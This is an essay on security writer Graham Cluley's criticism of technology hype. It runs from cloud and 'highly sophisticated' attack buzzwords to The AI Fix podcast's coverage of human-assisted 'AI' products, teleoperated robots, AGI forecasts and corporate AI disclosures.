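# Graham Cluley on AI hype, tech executives and "AI-powered" marketing

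## Before 2024: Cluley and the security industry's buzzwords

Graham Cluley is a British writer, speaker and podcaster on computer security. He has worked in or around the anti-virus business since the early 1990s and has long made fun of its buzzwords, such as "the cloud" and "highly sophisticated" attacks. From 2024 to January 2026 he also joked about artificial intelligence on *The AI Fix*, a weekly comedy news podcast he presented with Mark Stockley. Much of the comedy was about hype, meaning claims about a product, forecast or threat that go beyond the evidence offered for them. One common form is the label "AI-powered", which companies often use without explaining what the AI does.

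### From anti-virus programmer to podcaster

Cluley wrote computer games before he wrote security software. In the early 1990s the anti-virus company Dr Solomon's hired him as one of its first programmers, and he wrote the first Windows version of its Anti-Virus Toolkit. He later held senior posts at McAfee and then at Sophos, where he helped found the Naked Security blog, according to his *About* page. He has worked for himself since about 2013. He launched the podcast *Smashing Security* in December 2016 and still hosts it; episode 494 came out on 26 November 2026. He also gives paid talks, more than 300 so far by his own count, to audiences including NATO and the security industry's RSA Conference.

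Graham Cluley used to do a stage trick in which the audience shouted out the name of a piece of malware and he told them from memory what it did. Frodo, for example, added 4,096 bytes to the length of a file, and Stoned displayed a message on one start-up in eight saying that the PC was now stoned. He described the act in an interview published as *Malware Party Tricks and Cybersecurity Trends* (Mattingly, 2021), and said it had to end because criminals began to write malware for money, in quantities that nobody could memorise, and most of it did the same dull thing. The trick required him to know exactly what each program did, and much of his later mockery is aimed at companies that won't offer that sort of detail.

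When Cluley was studying computing at college, people were not sure that viruses existed. In A-Speakers' *Interview with Graham Cluley* (2017), he recalled that even Peter Norton, an American programmer well known for his PC utilities, had once declared them as real as the alligators in New York's sewers. A few years later, an anti-virus product went on sale with Norton's name on it. Cluley tells this as a joke and gives no date for the remark, but it is useful to remember when reading a professional sceptic, because Norton made the opposite error to hype and dismissed a real threat that sounded like an urban myth. Cluley had never encountered a virus when he joined a mailing list on the subject around 1990, and within a couple of years he was writing software to remove them.

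By the time Cluley was a spokesman for Sophos, the public readily believed in viruses, and part of his job was to calm people down. In early 2006, television news and some of the technology press repeated a story that the Nyxem worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, had probably infected 500,000 Windows computers and would strike on 3 February. Cluley warned that panic might do more damage than the worm. "Sit down, have a cup of tea," he wrote, advising people to check their defences. Tom's Hardware noted in its interview *Sophos' Graham Cluley* that early reports from Asia and Europe described minimal damage. The interview's headline also credited him with forecasting that the era of the widespread virus was ending. Within three years, however, the Conficker worm had spread to millions of machines.

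Sophos was a vendor too, and a rival accused it of the very thing Cluley disliked. Rakash Gupta, chief executive of the security company PineApp, charged Sophos and McAfee with "scare tactics and publicity seeking gimmicks". His main example against Sophos was a Facebook group, set up for the thirtieth birthday of spam, whose members swore never to buy anything that spam advertised. Cluley replied that the company's videos gave sensible advice and tried not to plug its products, according to ITPro's *Sophos hits back at 'scaremongering' accusations*. The spam pledge was a publicity stunt, but Cluley had one good piece of evidence for his defence. He said Sophos had told people that a patch would stop the Conficker worm without any anti-virus software, which an anti-virus company that only wanted to frighten customers would be unlikely to volunteer.

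### "Somebody else's computer"

Cluley's best-known contribution to the language of computing is his proposal that organisations replace every instance of "cloud" with "somebody else's computer". "The cloud" is the industry's name for storage and processing that customers rent on a provider's machines over the internet. He made the proposal in *Don't call it 'the cloud'. Call it 'someone else's computer'*, published on his own site in December 2013, which repeated the main point of an interview he had given to Danny Palmer of the magazine *Computing* late that year.

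Cluley meant the swap from "the cloud" to "somebody else's computer" to make buyers think about who holds their data. He thought the fashionable word had made organisations careless, so that they sent data to providers without asking how sensitive it was or what might happen to it there, especially if it was unencrypted. The new wording describes the same service but makes it clear that someone else owns the computer, which "cloud" had let people forget. A manager who reads "we keep the customer records on somebody else's computer" is likely to wonder who that somebody is and whether they can read the records.

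Cluley wrote that cloud services "can bring enormous value" to consumers and businesses, and he recommended the substitution for when people were "wearing our security hats". The phrase can prompt people to ask whether a service is safe, but it is a poor guide to the answer, because somebody else's computer may have better security and more backups than their own.

In a later post, *Stop calling it 'the cloud', start selling t-shirts…*, Cluley wrote that his joking remark to the press had become "a minor meme". A site called Security Memetics shortened it to "There is no cloud, just other people's computers", and sellers put the line on T-shirts and stickers, many of them with artwork by Chris Watterston. Cluley said he had made no money from any of it.

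The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, goes further than Cluley did. Its speaker profile, *Graham Cluley*, calls him the recognised originator of the saying that the cloud is just someone else's computer. But Will Styler, now a linguist at the University of California, San Diego, had already published the idea on a linguistics blog two years before Cluley's interview. Styler (2011), *"In the cloud", or on somebody else's computer?*, describes his new hobby of replacing "in the cloud" with "on somebody else's computer" whenever anyone said it, as in "all of our business information is backed up on somebody else's computer".

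The two men also shared the reasoning behind the phrase. Styler argued that Apple, then about to launch iCloud, described a service in which a user's document simply turns up on every device, with no mention of the servers in between. The replacement phrase mentioned the servers so that people would think "if only for a second" about whether they minded. He also made the same concession in more detail. He used cloud services himself, and he quoted a friend's point that a provider with good backups protects data from a house fire, which is one kind of security even if it doesn't stop the provider from looking at the data.

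Nothing suggests that Cluley had read Styler's blog. The substitution is obvious enough that two people could have thought of it separately, and someone else may have done so before either of them. Cluley claimed only that he had said something to the press that caught on, which is compatible with Styler having said it first, though the claim rests on Cluley's own account of how the meme spread. By 2021 he was joking about the credit. Discussing a recent data centre fire in the Mattingly interview, he complained that people assume the cloud is "somehow magical", when "as someone very wise once said" it's just somebody else's computer. If that computer blows up and nobody has made a backup, the data is gone.

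### "Highly sophisticated" attacks

"The cloud" was a flattering word for a product, but Cluley wrote more often about flattering descriptions of attackers. A company that has lost its customers' data looks less negligent if the attacker is described as brilliant, and companies that sell security products do better business if attackers in general are described that way.

In June 2014 the defence and security firm BAE Systems told the American broadcaster CNBC about a cyberattack on a hedge fund. BAE then admitted, in a statement quoted by Poynter (2014), that it had wrongly presented an "illustrative scenario" as a real client's case. In *BAE Systems didn't tell the truth about hedge fund cyberattack*, Cluley accused the firm of spreading FUD, the security industry's abbreviation for fear, uncertainty and doubt. He hoped that one employee had got carried away in front of the cameras and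 that BAE had not been telling potential customers the story as if it were true, a point BAE did not settle in its statement.

The following year, in *Targeted Attacks for Dummies*, Cluley observed that the chief executive of a breached company always blames a "highly sophisticated" attack, because the alternative is to admit that a common technique caught the company unprepared. Some also call it an APT, or advanced persistent threat, a term that usually refers to skilled, patient hackers backed by a government. Cluley cynically translated "advanced" as "smarter than us", "persistent" as "successful", and "threat" as "risk we accepted".

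His example was Operation Arid Viper, researchers' name for a campaign against Israeli government offices, military organisations and infrastructure providers. The hackers emailed their targets a compressed file containing a Windows screensaver file. Opening the screensaver played a short pornographic video while a second program gave the attackers control of the computer. "Welcome to 1998," Cluley wrote. He was right that the method of entry was old, but that doesn't show that the whole operation was amateurish, because a capable spy has no reason to use a rare technique on someone who will click on a pornographic film. His argument is stronger as a criticism of the victims' excuses than as an assessment of the attackers.

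TalkTalk, a British telecoms company, gave him a clearer example. After hackers broke in during 2015, its chief executive, Dido Harding, told Sky News that the attack had been "sophisticated and coordinated", according to a survey of such excuses by Engadget (2016). That December, Cluley tweeted that Harding would not discuss the specifics but was still calling the attack "highly sophisticated". The attackers had in fact used SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a part of a website that expects ordinary text, such as a search box, and a badly written site passes them to its database, which runs them. Cluley wrote in *Security firms need to stop exaggerating hacker's abilities* that any decent web programmer learns about SQL injection on the first day of a secure coding course and that a teenager could do it from a bedroom.

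That post, from February 2017, backed a speech by Ian Levy, technical director of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Levy had complained that the public's idea of the problem came from "massively incentivised companies". According to the BBC News report *Security firms 'overstate hackers' abilities to boost sales'*, he said their marketing portrayed hackers as masterminds who could be defeated only by the vendor's product, a "magic amulet". Cluley added the example of emails stolen from senior US Democrats. The theft had needed little more than a basic phishing message (an email that tricks someone into giving up a password), poor password habits and accounts without a second login check. Cluley argued that criminals don't need to be geniuses because "we make it too easy for them to succeed".

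Philip Lieberman, who ran a security software company, conceded to IBTimes UK, for *Are cybersecurity firms exaggerating the threat of hackers*, that some of his competitors produced a "never ending stream of hyperbole", but insisted that "the threat and consequences are real". Max Pritchard, who had worked in network security for twenty years, raised a harder objection in the comments under Cluley's post when he asked for evidence that scare tactics work at all. He said the buyers he knew easily ignored suppliers' exaggerations but struggled to persuade a board to spend money before anything had gone wrong. Neither Levy nor Cluley had offered any figures on whether scare tactics work.

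Another reader, John Lewis, objected that state-sponsored hackers had mounted sophisticated attacks on companies critical to British defence. Cluley agreed and said such attacks deserve to be taken seriously, but he replied that most businesses are far more likely to face ordinary attacks, and that dealing with those first would free resources for the rare ones. His complaint was about proportion, whereas Norton, by Cluley's account, had not accepted that viruses existed.

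In those years the security industry was already selling artificial intelligence under other names. Newer anti-virus firms advertised "next-generation" products built on machine learning, in which software learns from examples to tell harmful files from harmless ones. In WeLiveSecurity's *The Age of Dinosaurs* (2017), David Harley complained that these firms portrayed established products as outdated, although both kinds of product used machine learning and behaviour analysis. Harley was writing for ESET, an older vendor with an obvious interest in that argument. Around the same time, the technology site Ars Technica accused Cylance, one of the best-known "next generation" firms, of padding its test demonstrations with files that looked harmless so that rival products would seem to miss threats. Fortune (2017) noted that Cylance denied wrongdoing.

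Searches of Cluley's site found no post by him on "next-generation", "machine learning", "unhackable" or "AI-powered" security products, though they may have missed one. On this evidence, he has mocked security vendors much more for how they describe hackers than for how they describe their own AI.

His income also comes partly from the industry he mocks. The security vendors Bitdefender and Fortra publish some of his articles on their sites, and vendors sponsor his podcast, *Smashing Security*. In a 2026 episode he read an advertisement for Vanta, which automates security paperwork. He began by asking his guest for a "2 AM security worry" and moved on to "the really scary one". He therefore isn't a disinterested critic, though none of this shows that a sponsor ever influenced what he wrote.

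### *The AI Fix*

Stockley, Cluley's co-host on *The AI Fix*, also works in the security industry. He explained on *Smashing Security* that he is the cybersecurity evangelist at ThreatDown, the business arm of the anti-virus company Malwarebytes. In *Introducing… The AI Fix podcast*, Cluley billed the new show as a humorous look at the biggest technology revolution since the arrival of the internet. That is a large claim for a sceptic, and in the first episode, "AI doesn't exist", he tried to persuade Stockley that the title was true.

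A typical episode mixes odd items of AI news with a longer story from each presenter. In episode 81, from December 2025, the pair covered how an AI-generated photograph of a damaged bridge led Network Rail to delay 32 trains. Cluley then discussed deepfake teachers, and Stockley discussed AI systems that communicate by reading one another's internal states. These details come from the podcast's show notes, which are jokes as much as summaries and often credit opinions to "our hosts" together, so they are weak evidence of what Cluley himself thinks.

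Much of the show concerns large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, which are trained on huge amounts of text to continue or respond to text. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and there is no agreed test for it. An AI agent is a model that acts by itself, for example by browsing, buying, or running and deleting files.

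Cluley's last episode as a regular presenter was number 85, on 27 January 2026. Since episode 86, Stockley has presented with a different guest each time. The podcast's general description used to introduce "tech veterans Graham Cluley and Mark Stockley" but now mentions only Stockley and his guests. The show notes give no reason for the change.

The feed for *The AI Fix* also lists Anthropic, the maker of Claude, as a sponsor. The show regularly discusses the company. The sponsorship notice appears under old and new episodes, including many that Cluley presented, so it doesn't indicate when the sponsorship began or whether Cluley was still on the show then.

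## 2024 to 2025: products sold as AI that relied on people

In the first episode of *The AI Fix*, released on 15 April 2024, Cluley had less than fourteen minutes to convince Stockley that AI doesn't exist. He later said his theory began in a bad hotel room in San Francisco and took in "some Wizard of Oz style sleight of hand by Amazon", a reference to the claim that the technology in Amazon's checkout-free shops relied on workers in India. His last piece of evidence was that ChatGPT would not insult the pop singer Gary Barlow for him.

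Cluley was joking, but the Amazon part drew on real reporting. Over the next year and a half, the show returned to the theme when discussing a shopping app, a meeting assistant and several humanoid robots.

### Amazon's "Just Walk Out" shops

Just Walk Out is an Amazon system that lets customers take products and leave without going to a till. Customers identify themselves at the gate, for example with a bank card, and the system gives each of them a temporary code. Ceiling cameras follow them and register when a hand touches a product. Weight sensors on the shelves help detect small items such as chewing gum, which the cameras don't capture well. The software adds each item to a virtual basket, removes it if the customer puts it back, and charges for whatever is left when they walk out.

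In a promotional article from September 2023, Amazon quoted Gérard Medioni, who led the scientists behind the system, as saying that to anyone who didn't know the technology "it feels like magic". He described a coach party of 90 people who all shopped on one credit card. Amazon explained that it had trained the software partly on computer-generated videos of imaginary shoppers, and claimed that the software could recognise millions of actions "without making mistakes". The article did not mention human reviewers.

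Four months earlier, the technology news site The Information had reported that in mid-2022 Amazon was using over 1,000 workers in India for tasks such as labelling images and videos to train the Just Walk Out system and double-checking some transactions. Amazon disputed the number of workers but acknowledged both kinds of work. Hardly anyone noticed the report, according to The Information's *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature* (2024), perhaps because people were not yet sceptical about anything with AI in it. The newsletter article *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* gives the most damaging figure from that reporting, about 700 human reviews for every 1,000 sales in mid-2022. Amazon's target was 20 to 50, so the actual rate was 14 to 35 times the target.

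The story spread only in April 2024, when Amazon said it was removing Just Walk Out from 28 Amazon Fresh and two Whole Foods grocery shops in the United States. By then the story had changed, and some articles said that people in India watched shoppers live. Amazon (2024) called such reports "erroneous" and said its staff labelled real and computer-generated shopping data but did not watch live video to produce receipts. However, a spokesperson told Retail Dive that staff might also validate "a small minority of shopping visits" where the software could not determine purchases with complete confidence.

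Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, gave a fuller account in an interview with Del Rey (2024), in *Amazon’s co-inventor of ‘Just Walk Out’ tech*. The software estimates its confidence about each event, and a person may check the video if the estimate falls below a threshold. Staff also study cases close to the threshold to find out what would have raised the software's confidence estimate. Kumar said people reviewed only a small share of receipts but would not say what share. He said "that sounds high" about the figure of 700 in 1,000, though he agreed that staff had tagged a significant portion of the early transactions in the large shops. He said they did this afterwards to train the algorithms.

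Amazon's denial covers only live video, but a reviewer could correct a bill from a recording, because the customer gets the receipt after leaving. The more important question is what the 700 reviews were for. Labelling data for training is a normal part of building this kind of software, but if the reviewers were correcting customers' bills, people were doing much of a job that Amazon had advertised as automatic. Kumar's account supports the training explanation, while *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* says that staff also reviewed cases where the system failed. Amazon could have settled the matter by publishing the proportion of receipts that a person checks before they are sent.

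Even the unflattering reading doesn't support Cluley's conclusion. If there were 700 reviews per 1,000 sales, at least 300 of those sales went through without one. A system that needs a lot of checking can still be software, and most image-recognition systems learn from examples that people have labelled. In the Gary Barlow example, a chatbot could hardly refuse to insult someone without processing the request. The Amazon case is much better evidence about marketing, because Amazon's 2023 article left out a large workforce, much as the term "the cloud" leaves out the fact that the computers belong to someone else.

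The grocery shops lost the system for reasons beyond the exposure of the trick. Kumar told Del Rey that people doing a big weekly shop wanted a running total and confirmation that their coupons had worked, which Amazon's "Dash" trolleys could show them on a screen. The trolleys were also cheaper, since their cost depends on the number of shoppers and not on the area that cameras have to cover. Kumar had an obvious interest in that explanation, and slow technical progress may also have played a part. In 2026 Amazon was closing its own Amazon Go and Amazon Fresh shops, but Just Walk Out operated in more than 360 locations belonging to other businesses, in five countries, up from about 140 such locations in April 2024. Amazon's *What is Just Walk Out technology, and how does it work?* says that a new AI model introduced in 2024 improved the system's accuracy, but gives no rate of human review.

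### Nate and Fireflies

In April 2025, a year after the Amazon joke, Cluley found a case that fitted it better. In episode 47 of The AI Fix, he "discovers an AI that's just a warehouse full of people", as the podcast describes it. The product was Nate, an app that offered to complete a purchase on almost any shopping website with a single tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, had told investors that Nate's AI could do this without human intervention, except in unusual cases when the software got stuck.

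US prosecutors charged Saniger with fraud that month. They allege that Nate's true automation rate was effectively zero per cent, and that contractors at a call centre in the Philippines were completing the purchases by hand. Nate had raised more than $40 million. Automation mattered to investors because software can handle each additional purchase for almost nothing, whereas a contractor has to be paid for each one. An investor who believed in the automation would therefore have valued Nate as a software company.

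Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025. The court released him on a $250,000 bond that allows him to live in Spain, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). The zero per cent figure is still an allegation that prosecutors must prove.

Episode 77, in November 2025, covered Fireflies, a billion-dollar AI company that makes meeting notes. One of its founders had revealed that "his first AI was just two dudes on a Zoom call". The two men were the founders themselves, who had told early customers that an AI would join their meetings, then dialled in, sat silently and took notes by hand.

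Product designers sometimes test an idea by having a person secretly play the part of the machine, which they call a "Wizard of Oz" prototype. It is a sensible way to learn whether anybody wants a product before spending years building it, and volunteers in a design study normally find out afterwards. But Fireflies' customers were paying, and they had let two strangers listen to their meetings in the belief that only software was present. The company later built the software, which doesn't excuse this but does make the founders' story very different from the one prosecutors tell about Nate.

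### Humanoid robots and their operators

When the product is a robot, the hidden person usually controls it from a distance, which is called teleoperation. The operator typically wears a headset that shows the view from the robot's cameras, and the robot's arms and hands copy the operator's movements. Software may still handle balance and walking. A teleoperated demonstration can therefore be a fair test of a robot's motors, joints and grip, but it gives very little evidence about whether the robot could work out what to do by itself.

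In episode 20 of *The AI Fix*, in October 2024, Cluley billed Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, as "the robot that can't be trusted to fold a t-shirt". The episode's links include Tesla's first announcement of the project in 2021, when the "robot" on stage was a man dancing in a bodysuit. He was obviously not a working product, but Tesla's later demonstrations were easier to misread.

In January 2024 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, posted a video in which the company's Optimus robot took a shirt out of a basket and folded it on a table. Viewers spotted a gloved hand at the edge of the picture, moving in time with the robot's. Musk then added that Optimus could not yet do this autonomously, but certainly would. The video showed that the robot's hand could handle cloth, but anyone who saw only the first post would have thought the robot could fold a shirt on its own.

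At Tesla's event near Los Angeles that October, Optimus robots walked among the guests, chatted, played rock paper scissors and served drinks. Musk told the audience that the robots would walk among them, but did not explain from the stage how much people were controlling the robots. Guests could ask the robots directly, which people watching at home could not do. An operator speaking through one robot admitted that a human was assisting it, while another robot gave a coy answer about how much of it was AI. One report that The AI Fix linked to was headed "Elon Musk's Beer-Pouring Optimus Robots Are Not Autonomous". Walking safely through a crowd was a real achievement for the hardware, but the conversation that made the robots seem so advanced depended most on people.

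The Norwegian-American company 1X was more open about NEO, a home robot that it put on sale in October 2025 for $20,000. The AI Fix joked in episode 75 that NEO "really does have a person inside it", because a person wearing a headset can control it remotely. 1X said that NEO would do some chores by itself and that an owner could book a 1X employee to take control for those it had not learned. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told the Wall Street Journal that early customers would have to accept this. The newspaper's reporter, Joanna Stern, saw NEO slowly fetch water and load a dishwasher, with an operator controlling it throughout.

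A buyer who read about NEO before paying could therefore learn that people would help operate it and that this would reduce the owner's privacy. 1X promised that operators would connect only with the owner's permission, and that owners could put rooms off limits. The promotional film still suggested that the robot was nearly ready to help around the house, so the company can fairly be accused of hype, but it did not hide its use of human operators.

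Børnich defended the arrangement by saying that 1X could not improve the product without data from homes. This is the best argument robot makers have. Each time an operator picks up a cup, the robot records what its cameras saw and how the operator moved. Engineers can train a model on thousands of these recordings to predict the right movement from the picture, much as Amazon's staff labelled videos so that software could learn who had taken what. There is some evidence that this works. Figure, a rival American company, trained its Helix model on about 500 hours of teleoperated recordings, and by August 2025, when The AI Fix covered a laundry-folding robot in episode 64, Figure's humanoid was folding towels with no operator.

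The argument justifies using operators but not leaving them out of a video, since the recordings are equally useful if the audience knows about the operators. A company that makes this argument also commits itself to progress that others can measure, because a robot that is learning should need less help with the same chores each year. The Optimus and NEO demonstrations are now between one and three years old, and they are poor evidence of what either robot can do unaided at the end of 2026.

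After enough stories like Nate's, people start to assume without checking that a machine is really a person, and they can be wrong. In November 2025 the Chinese company XPeng showed a humanoid robot that walked so naturally that many viewers decided there was a person inside. Its staff cut open the robot's covering on stage to show the machinery. The show covered this in episode 76 under the link "Robot sheds its skin to prove it is a robot".

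Musk's forecasts go far beyond any of these demonstrations. Episode 43, in March 2025, linked to his prediction of 10 billion humanoid robots by 2040, at $20,000 to $25,000 each. Cluley makes clear in *The AI Fix #43* that the robot segment that week was Stockley's, so the choice of material is weak evidence of Cluley's own view. Reaching 10 billion from almost nothing in sixteen years would take an average of more than 600 million robots a year, about seven times the world's current output of motor vehicles. At Musk's prices, they would cost $200 trillion to $250 trillion altogether. Factories make over a billion smartphones a year, so the number isn't physically absurd, but phones are much simpler and people had already shown that they wanted them. The forecast has fourteen years left to run. It depends on robots doing useful work without an operator, which the teleoperated demonstrations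 could not establish.

### When human help is a deception

Nate and NEO can both be mocked for having a person inside the machine, but the two companies are accused of very different things. Prosecutors say that Saniger lied about how Nate worked in order to obtain money, which would be fraud whatever the technology. NEO's maker told customers about its operators before they paid. A slow robot sometimes controlled by a stranger looking through its cameras may have been a bad purchase at $20,000, but customers could know what they were buying.

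Amazon and Tesla fall between these. Amazon left its reviewers out of its promotional article but acknowledged them when The Information asked, and Musk corrected the impression given by the shirt video only after posting it. Neither omission amounts to the fraud alleged against Nate, but both companies made a product look more independent than it was and left journalists or sharp-eyed viewers to point out the people involved. Fireflies is harder to excuse than its founders' cheerful account suggests, because they told paying customers that the human note-takers were an AI instead of just not mentioning them.

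## 2024 to January 2026: executives' claims about AGI, new models and profits

Several of the AI forecasts that *The AI Fix* covered can now be checked because their dates have passed. Most of them came up in the short news items, which both presenters discussed. Elsewhere, Stockley usually explained AGI and the new models, while Cluley more often discussed the companies and the people who run them.

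### OpenAI's five levels and the meaning of AGI

In the summer of 2024 Stockley tested his co-host's patience with OpenAI's roadmap to AGI, which Cluley called "terrifying" in *The AI Fix #9*. Cluley's headline called it "five steps to Skynet", after the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. The roadmap was a scale that OpenAI had shown its staff that July. Level 1 systems are chatbots that can hold a conversation. Level 2 systems, or "reasoners", solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate. Level 3 systems, or "agents", can spend days acting on a user's behalf. Level 4 systems, or "innovators", help to invent things, and level 5 systems do the work of a whole organisation. OpenAI told its staff that it was at level 1 and close to level 2.

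The scale has held up better than the joke about it. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. It is hard to dispute that AI has reached level 4 in mathematics. An internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, and mathematicians using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The case for level 5 is weaker, because people still direct the teams of agents behind the largest projects.

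However, the scale doesn't define what counts as reaching each level, so OpenAI can decide that for itself. The company's formal definition of AGI, which the University of Edinburgh's *GPT-5* quotes, is a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Altman used a similar measure in February 2025 for Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. His "very approximate vibe" was that it could do a single-digit percentage of all economically valuable tasks in the world. The AI Fix joked that nobody had noticed. Altman didn't list the tasks or give a method of counting them, so the percentage was only an impression.

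Stockley presented a more careful attempt in October 2025, in *The AI Fix #74*, when he explained, in Cluley's words, "what AGI really means – and how close we are". *A Definition of AGI*, the paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that he discussed, takes a well-educated adult as its standard. It divides intelligence into ten abilities, borrowed from psychologists' research on people, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. The method is useful because it exposes particular gaps, such as GPT-5's score of zero for storing new long-term memories. The total is harder to interpret, because an employee who forgot everything overnight would be useless in many jobs, however well they did on the other nine abilities.

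### The launch of GPT-5

The evening before OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, Altman posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying space station from *Star Wars*, without explaining it. At the launch he compared using the model to talking to a PhD-level expert in any subject. The company called GPT-5 "a significant step along the path to AGI". Its presenters then showed a bar chart of coding scores on which the bar for 52.8% was taller than the bar for 69.1%, and the bars for 69.1% and 30.8% were the same height. Altman admitted to a "mega chart screwup".

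Cluley titled that week's episode, *The AI Fix #63*, "GPT-5 is the best AI ever", but he left the analysis to his co-host and used his own segment to discuss chatbots that imitate the dead. According to Cluley, Stockley asked whether the model was AGI "or just a fancy purple background". It was fair to criticise the charts in a launch that promised expert-level intelligence, but they were evidence of a careless presentation and had no bearing on how good the model was.

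About four weeks later, in *The AI Fix #67*, Stockley returned to the subject and explained why GPT-5 was, in Cluley's words, "better than you think". He linked to an article arguing that the model had been a great leap forward that people failed to notice. They may have missed this because OpenAI had released several stronger models between GPT-4, in March 2023, and GPT-5, so regular users had already received much of the improvement gradually. Altman's Death Star post had also led them to expect something enormous.

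AI was still improving when a University of Edinburgh article, published after the launch, asked whether it had "just plateaued". Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, has found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. OpenAI's "significant step" now looks like a reasonable description. The show deserves credit for revising its first impression within a month, although it was Stockley who took the second look.

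### Forecasts by Amodei and Musk

In March 2025 The AI Fix linked to an article headed "Anthropic CEO says AI could be smarter than all humans by next year". The link probably accompanied the show's joke about having to reorder society completely by December. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been more careful in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He described a system smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields, and wrote that it "could come as early as 2026" but might take much longer.

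With less than a month of 2026 left, the headline's version has not come true. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The models tended to stop at their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. Epoch is one small organisation with unusual work, and two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, but a system smarter than all humans should have met Epoch's standard on at least one task.

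Amodei's own version of the forecast has held up better. Models that miss the key findings in a research task still don't meet a Nobel prizewinner's standard in most fields, but they have surpassed it in mathematics. Anyone who laughed at the whole forecast in March 2025 would have been badly wrong about mathematics.

Two or three months later the show covered another of Amodei's warnings, that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. The episode's links also included *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, a study of Danish workers that found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours. The pairing was sensible, but Amodei had said the losses could come within one to five years, and a study of earlier chatbots cannot settle what later ones will do.

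Elon Musk's September 2025 forecast was also exaggerated in a headline. The AI Fix linked to an article headed "Elon Musk says the next version of Grok AI will match human intelligence", but Musk had written only that his company xAI had "a chance" of reaching AGI with Grok 5. The following month he put that chance at 10%.

Musk's bolder claim was his timetable for Grok 5, which he had said would be out before the end of 2025. In November 2026 he was still describing it as a future model. *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (International Business Times UK, November 2026) reported that he conceded Grok 4.8 fell short of Claude Opus 5.5. He predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months. Anthropic had released the stronger Fable 5.2 the day before, so even if Musk is right this time, Grok 5 will have beaten a model that was no longer Anthropic's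 best. The show also covered his forecasts for robots, which run much further into the future.

Altman has since told *Time* magazine that AGI is imminent, according to the podcast AI Explained, which summed up the forecast as "AGI in 2026". There is no agreed test for AGI, so he could claim at almost any time that the forecast had come true.

### The quarrel between Musk and Altman

In August 2025, Cluley devoted his segment to "the spat between Elon Musk and Sam Altman". Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and later started xAI to compete with it. He sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging "deceit of Shakespearean proportions". In February 2025 he led a $97.4 billion bid for the company, and Altman replied by offering to buy Twitter for a tenth of that.

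The August argument began when Musk accused Apple of favouring ChatGPT in its App Store rankings and claimed that only OpenAI could reach the top. DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor, had topped the same chart that January, which counts against his claim. Altman replied that Musk was said to manipulate his own social network, X, to benefit himself and his companies. Musk then posted a ChatGPT answer that rated him more trustworthy than Altman, while an answer from Grok, his own company's chatbot, supported Altman. Cluley's links for the episode include both answers.

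Cluley liked the story, probably because each man's chatbot had given an answer that favoured his rival. Both answers were worthless as evidence, because a chatbot's answer can change with the wording of the question or the pages it finds. Musk was running one of the largest AI companies in the world, yet he presented a chatbot's one-word answer as evidence of good character.

Cluley's last regular episode, in January 2026, covered another argument between the two, over whose technology had killed more people. Later that year the 2024 lawsuit went to a three-week trial in Oakland, California, over whether OpenAI's leaders had in effect stolen a charity. The court ruled against Musk, KQED reported. His complaint about the App Store was separate.

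### Earnings calls and regulatory filings

Cluley's most substantial segment on corporate claims came in October 2025, in *The AI Fix #72*, where he contrasted "earning calls full of sunshine" with "SEC filings full of dread". On an earnings call, executives present their company's latest results to investors and answer questions. The filings are annual reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, made on Form 10-K, in which companies must disclose important risks to their business.

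The contrast came from a *Financial Times* analysis, which Cluley linked to in its Irish Times republication, *Top companies keep talking about AI* (2025). The newspaper used AI tools to find and categorise mentions of AI in the filings and call transcripts of S&P 500 companies, an index of about 500 large American companies, and people then checked the results. Executives at 374 of the companies had mentioned AI on calls over the previous twelve months, and 87% of those calls were wholly positive about it. In the filings for 2024, more than half of the S&P 500 companies listed AI as a cybersecurity risk. Their second most common worry was that their own AI projects would fail.

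Coca-Cola's executives sounded excited about AI on a call in February 2025, although the company was mainly using it to make a television commercial. Meta was spending billions on AI while warning shareholders that it could not promise any benefit to its products, efficiency or profits.

Cluley also linked to material on the rapid growth of these warnings. The Conference Board (2025), a business research organisation, found that the share of S&P 500 companies reporting AI-related risks rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, counting filings available by mid-August. Vien (2025) gave the 2024 figure as 58% in *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI*.

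Taken alone, the gap between the calls and the filings is weaker evidence than Cluley's contrast suggests. Shareholders can sue a company that hid a risk, but listing one has almost no downside, so lawyers have good reason to add AI once competitors have. Executives on a call have an incentive to play down risks. The same company would probably discuss a new factory cheerfully on a call and gloomily in a filing.

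Some of the dread was nonetheless justified. Cluley also linked to a story about the consultancy Deloitte, which agreed to refund part of its fee to the Australian government for a report containing apparent AI errors. Another link concerned court filings in which Meta employees discussed training AI on copyrighted material. Meta warned in its 10-K of large legal settlements over such training.

The *Financial Times* found that most companies described the benefits of AI only vaguely. Many of those that gave specifics were selling things to the people building data centres. First Solar and Entergy expected to sell more energy, Freeport-McMoRan expected a better price for its copper, and Caterpillar's energy business was already growing. These companies make money when others spend on AI, whether or not the AI is useful.

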